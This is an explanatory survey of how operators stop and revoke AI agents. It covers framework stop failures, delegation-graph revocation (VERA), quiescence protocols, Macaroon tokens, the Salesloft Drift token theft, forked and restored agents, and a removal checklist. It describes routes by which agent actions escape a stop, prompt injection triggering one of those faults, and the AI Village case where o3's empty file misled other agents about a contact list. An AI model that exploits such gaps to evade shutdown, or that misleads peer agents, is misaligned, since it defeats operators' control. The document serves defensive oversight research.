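Even an operator who controls the software that runs an agent may fail to stop its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks that run agents and carry out their tool calls, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests recorded when each action took effect. They used plain functions in place of a language model, so the results reflect the frameworks and not a model's choices.

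None of the six frameworks reliably prevented actions after a stop. A tool running in a separate thread could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Some frameworks reported that an action had timed out, but the action then took effect. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but they paused only the branch waiting for approval, so a second action the agent had requested at the same time could go ahead before the person answered.

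With live models, this last fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which hid the fault, but a prompt injection could trigger it. Khan's remedy is to send every action through a separate gate, which refuses further actions from a cancelled run. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

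### A sub-agent with two parents

Stopping sub-agents is harder when they work for more than one agent. Suppose a company authorises agent A to book appointments and agent B to send invoices. Both delegate to agent C, which looks up customers' details, and C delegates to agent D, which sends emails:

root → A, root → B, A → C, B → C, C → D

The root is the company's original grant of authority. The company decides that A should no longer use C and withdraws the delegation A → C. A system that revokes the subtree below that delegation removes C and D, so B can no longer send invoices. But C still has authority through B, so a more precise system would leave both working.

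Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define precisely who should lose authority. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, then

lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the root by a chain of valid delegations, and the backslash means "leaving out". Withdrawing A → C leaves all four agents connected, so none loses authority. Withdrawing C → D would disconnect only D.

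If an attacker has hijacked C, the company has to withdraw both A → C and B → C. Withdrawing both cuts off C and D, but withdrawing only one disconnects nobody, so a system that calculates each effect separately on the original graph and combines the results revokes nobody. The system has to remove both delegations from the graph before working out who is still connected.

Liu and colleagues set five requirements for a revocation system:

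1. A revocation names the delegation that it withdraws, and not a whole credential, agent or subtree.
2. An agent keeps its authority if another valid path connects it to the root.
3. An agent with no valid path left loses its authority, even if a different organisation runs it.
4. A verifier can check the result using signed evidence that it already holds.
5. Several withdrawals at once produce the correct joint result.

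To meet the fourth requirement, the issuer sends verifiers a list of the agents that have lost authority and a list of those that have kept it. For each agent that has kept authority, the issuer includes one signed path from the root. For each agent that has lost it, the issuer includes a signed list of all the delegations the agent had accepted, each of which must be revoked or come from another agent that has lost authority. In the hijacking example, the company has revoked both of C's delegations, and D's only delegation comes from C. Together, the two lists of agents must also match a signed roster, so the issuer can't leave an agent out.

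The method assumes that any one path of authorization is enough for an agent to keep running. A payment agent that needs approval from two managers requires a different rule, because it should stop when either manager withdraws approval.

### Testing VERA

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and recorded 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents. They then selected 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another parent. In all 320, subtree revocation wrongly removed the shared agent, while VERA kept it.

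Across 1,960 withdrawals, subtree revocation gave the right result 35.7% of the time. Revocation that stopped at one organisation's boundary was right 49.0% of the time and missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect should have crossed the boundary. VERA was always right by definition, because the researchers judged every method by VERA's own formula. Only the other methods' error rates are informative, and they depend on workflows the researchers designed.

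Of 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 independent LangGraph applications, 31 contained a step with several parents. This suggests that sharing is common, although a link between steps in a program isn't necessarily a delegation of authority. In random graphs, calculating withdrawals separately and then combining them missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second. A verifier does this once, when the revocation arrives, not for every request. VERA does not cover how the revocation reaches the verifier.

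### When all work under a grant has ended

VERA determines which agents keep their authority but doesn't cover work they have already accepted. After the company withdraws A → C, agent C may still have a job from A in its queue, and it could finish it using the authority it holds from B.

In the main example of *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, two separate grants support a shared worker. An agent acting under the first grant places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. The worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Deleting the worker would prevent this, but would also end its legitimate work under the second grant.

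The paper's goal is "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which nothing left over from one grant can cause another protected action. Work under other grants can continue. The protocol has four main steps:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so agents can't delegate any further authority under it.
2. Every service that carries out protected actions installs a fence, a rule that rejects later actions relying on the retired grant.
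3. Each service accounts for everything that could still carry the old authority, such as credentials, queued messages, timers and reservations. Each item must end or move to another grant that is sufficient by itself. The service also records any actions it accepted before the fence.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that services sent each other against those they received. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.

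The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" if some work is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns missing evidence into a "quiescent" verdict. An operator may therefore be unable to certify a shutdown if one outside service offers no status query, fence, expiry date or final receipt. A "quiescent" verdict also doesn't reverse a purchase that a service accepted before its fence.

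The test consisted of 17 scenarios on local software. A late action went through in both scenarios that relied on a cancellation notice alone, and in the one that retired the grant without installing a fence. When the system retired the grant and installed a fence, the service rejected the late action in all four scenarios, including one with a restart and one with a process using outdated data. No real providers took part, so the test doesn't show whether outside companies would install fences or disclose what is in their queues.

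### Receiving an order and carrying it out

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues add a general argument to the gateway experiments described earlier. They divide revocation into six stages. In the first four, the issuer records the revocation and queues a notice, and the receiver acknowledges the notice and stores it. They call a revocation complete only after the last two stages, which are confirmation from every gateway and a set period without further effects.

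Evidence from the first four stages can't prove that the revocation worked, because those stages can go identically whether or not every gateway then learns of the revocation. If the connection to one gateway fails, the agent can still delete a file through that gateway.

The researchers compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule that required only that the notice be stored was wrong in seven cases. The rule that required every gateway's confirmation was wrong in five, and in three of those a gateway had allowed a call or a change had gone through. The full six-stage rule was right in all eight. The researchers built the cases to expose such mistakes, so the results don't show how often they happen in practice.

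VERA, the quiescence protocol and the six-stage rule come from three preprints dated August to October 2026. The preprints mainly test their own prototypes, and Liu and Yu worked on two of the three.

### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

An issuer may not know which credentials to revoke. With OAuth token exchange, an agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for its sub-agent, so the server can keep track of every token. South describes two alternatives, Macaroons and Biscuits, which an agent can narrow without contacting the server. This saves time and works offline, but the issuer may have no record of the narrower tokens.

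A Macaroon does this with a keyed hash, a function whose result nobody can compute without the key:

signature(0) = HMAC(issuer's secret key, token identifier)

signature(i) = HMAC(signature(i − 1), restriction i)

An agent with a token for reading and writing a folder can add the restriction "read only" before passing the token to a sub-agent. It uses the current signature as the key to compute a new one, then passes on the token with only the new signature. The sub-agent can add "until noon" in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because it never had the earlier signature. The service that holds the secret key checks the token by recomputing the whole chain of signatures.

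The issuer takes no part in this and may have no record of the narrower tokens. Every copy carries the original identifier, so a service that has received the revocation notice can refuse the original token and all those derived from it. Like subtree revocation, this also stops sub-agents that did nothing wrong. A service that hasn't received the notice will accept all the tokens. An expiry date on the original token is more dependable, because it can't be removed from any token derived from the original.

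Stopping everything the agent set in motion is harder when its work crosses company boundaries. The VERA paper points out that an OAuth server revokes only the tokens it issued, and that SPIFFE, the standard for identifying running programs, manages credentials within a single domain. Other companies can learn of a revocation through shared security signals, but only if they have agreed to receive and act on them.

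### The Salesloft Drift theft

A data theft in August 2025 shows how much can remain after a central revocation. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies store customer records. Thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

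Stolen tokens caused the breach, and the chat agent did not misbehave. According to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders gained access to its GitHub account between March and June. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published a timeline of the attack on its Salesforce account. An intruder logged in on 12 August and explored the account over the next few days. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned that it was affected on 23 August. The revocation covered every customer at once, which no peer could have done, but it came three days after the intruder had copied Cloudflare's data.

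Revoking Drift's tokens also left other credentials valid, because Drift had never held them. Customers had pasted secrets into their support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the email tokens, about eight days after Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens.

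### Copies, forks and restored versions

A revocation also has to cover the right target. That is usually one running copy of the agent, but if a flaw in the agent's instructions caused the misbehaviour, every copy with those instructions is suspect. If the owner is using the agents for fraud, the owner's account has to be revoked too.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, distinguish an agent's code and configuration from its "generation", meaning one authorised lifetime of that code. Two copies can have identical files but belong to different generations, so an operator can revoke one without the other. Their protocol covers four situations in which an agent's authority could multiply or return:

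- **Forking.** An agent with permission to spend $100 splits into two copies. If each inherits the full permission, together they can spend $200. The protocol divides whatever is left, so if the original has spent $30, the copies share $70.
- **Offline copies.** An operator revokes an agent while one of its copies is offline. The copy later starts another, which presents an old permission. The service therefore checks the agent's whole ancestry for revocations before each protected action.
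- **Replacement.** An operator starts a new version and then disables the old one. If the system crashes between the two steps, both versions can act. The protocol makes the change in a single database transaction.
- **Rollback.** An operator restores last week's version of an agent. The restored version gets a new generation number, and doesn't regain a revoked credential or money that the agent has already spent.

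Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions through each of two interfaces, and all 64 results were as intended. They also connected the protocol to one modified agent from each of two existing systems for self-changing agents. The prototype did not verify who was making a request, so a real deployment would have to add that check. It also can't determine whether the restored software is clean, and a backup made after a prompt injection may contain the malicious text in the agent's memory.

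These checks work only if the system can identify a new agent as a descendant of an old one. An owner can avoid them by registering the agent as new and unrelated, and reputation systems have the same weakness. Under the trust formula of Müller and colleagues, an agent with eight bad experiences and no good ones has a trust level of 0.1. If it returns under a new name, it starts again at 0.5. Reputation and exclusion therefore need an identity that persists through copying and restarts, and that the owner can't easily replace. A verified owner account could provide this, and would also limit Sybil attacks.

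### What each method leaves behind

Local exclusion and central revocation miss different things:

| | Peers ignore the agent | An authority revokes its credential |
|---|---|---|
| Its new messages to those peers | No longer have any effect | Still have an effect if the peers don't check the credential |
| Its direct access to services | Continues | Ends at each service that enforces the revocation |
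| Sub-agents it authorised | Keep working | Keep working unless the revocation covers delegations |
| Jobs already in a queue | Run | Run unless the service checks authority again |
| False information that peers have accepted | Stays in use | Stays in use |
| The same software under a new name | Peers treat it as a stranger | Gets a new credential unless registration identifies the owner |

Removing an agent doesn't correct what it told the others. In the AI Village, banning o3 would not have deleted the empty file that led other agents to believe o3's contact list was real. Someone has to trace which agents used the false information and which decisions they based on it.

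### Checking that a removal is complete

An operator can combine these findings into a series of checks:

1. **Identity.** The revocation names the running copy, and the operator has looked for other copies with the same fault.
2. **Descendants.** Every agent that depended entirely on the removed agent's authority has lost access, including those at other companies. Shared agents that continue can show another valid path.
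3. **Secrets.** The operator has replaced every other credential that the agent held or could have read, including any in stolen data.
4. **Enforcement.** Every service on a complete list has confirmed that it refuses the old credential, and a harmless test request with that credential fails.
5. **Unfinished work.** Each queued job, timer and reservation has ended or moved to another grant, and no messages between services are unaccounted for.
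6. **Information.** Agents that relied on the removed agent's messages have checked or discarded what it told them.
7. **Return.** The owner can't restore the agent's access by copying it, rolling it back or registering it again.
8. **Effects.** Independent records of files, databases and payments show no further changes by the agent or its descendants during a set period.

If an operator can't complete one of the checks, the result is unknown, and the operator should keep the affected permissions blocked where possible. The last check has to run for longer than the longest delay the agent could have set. For example, if the agent could schedule payments a month ahead, a week without activity is little evidence that no payments are pending.
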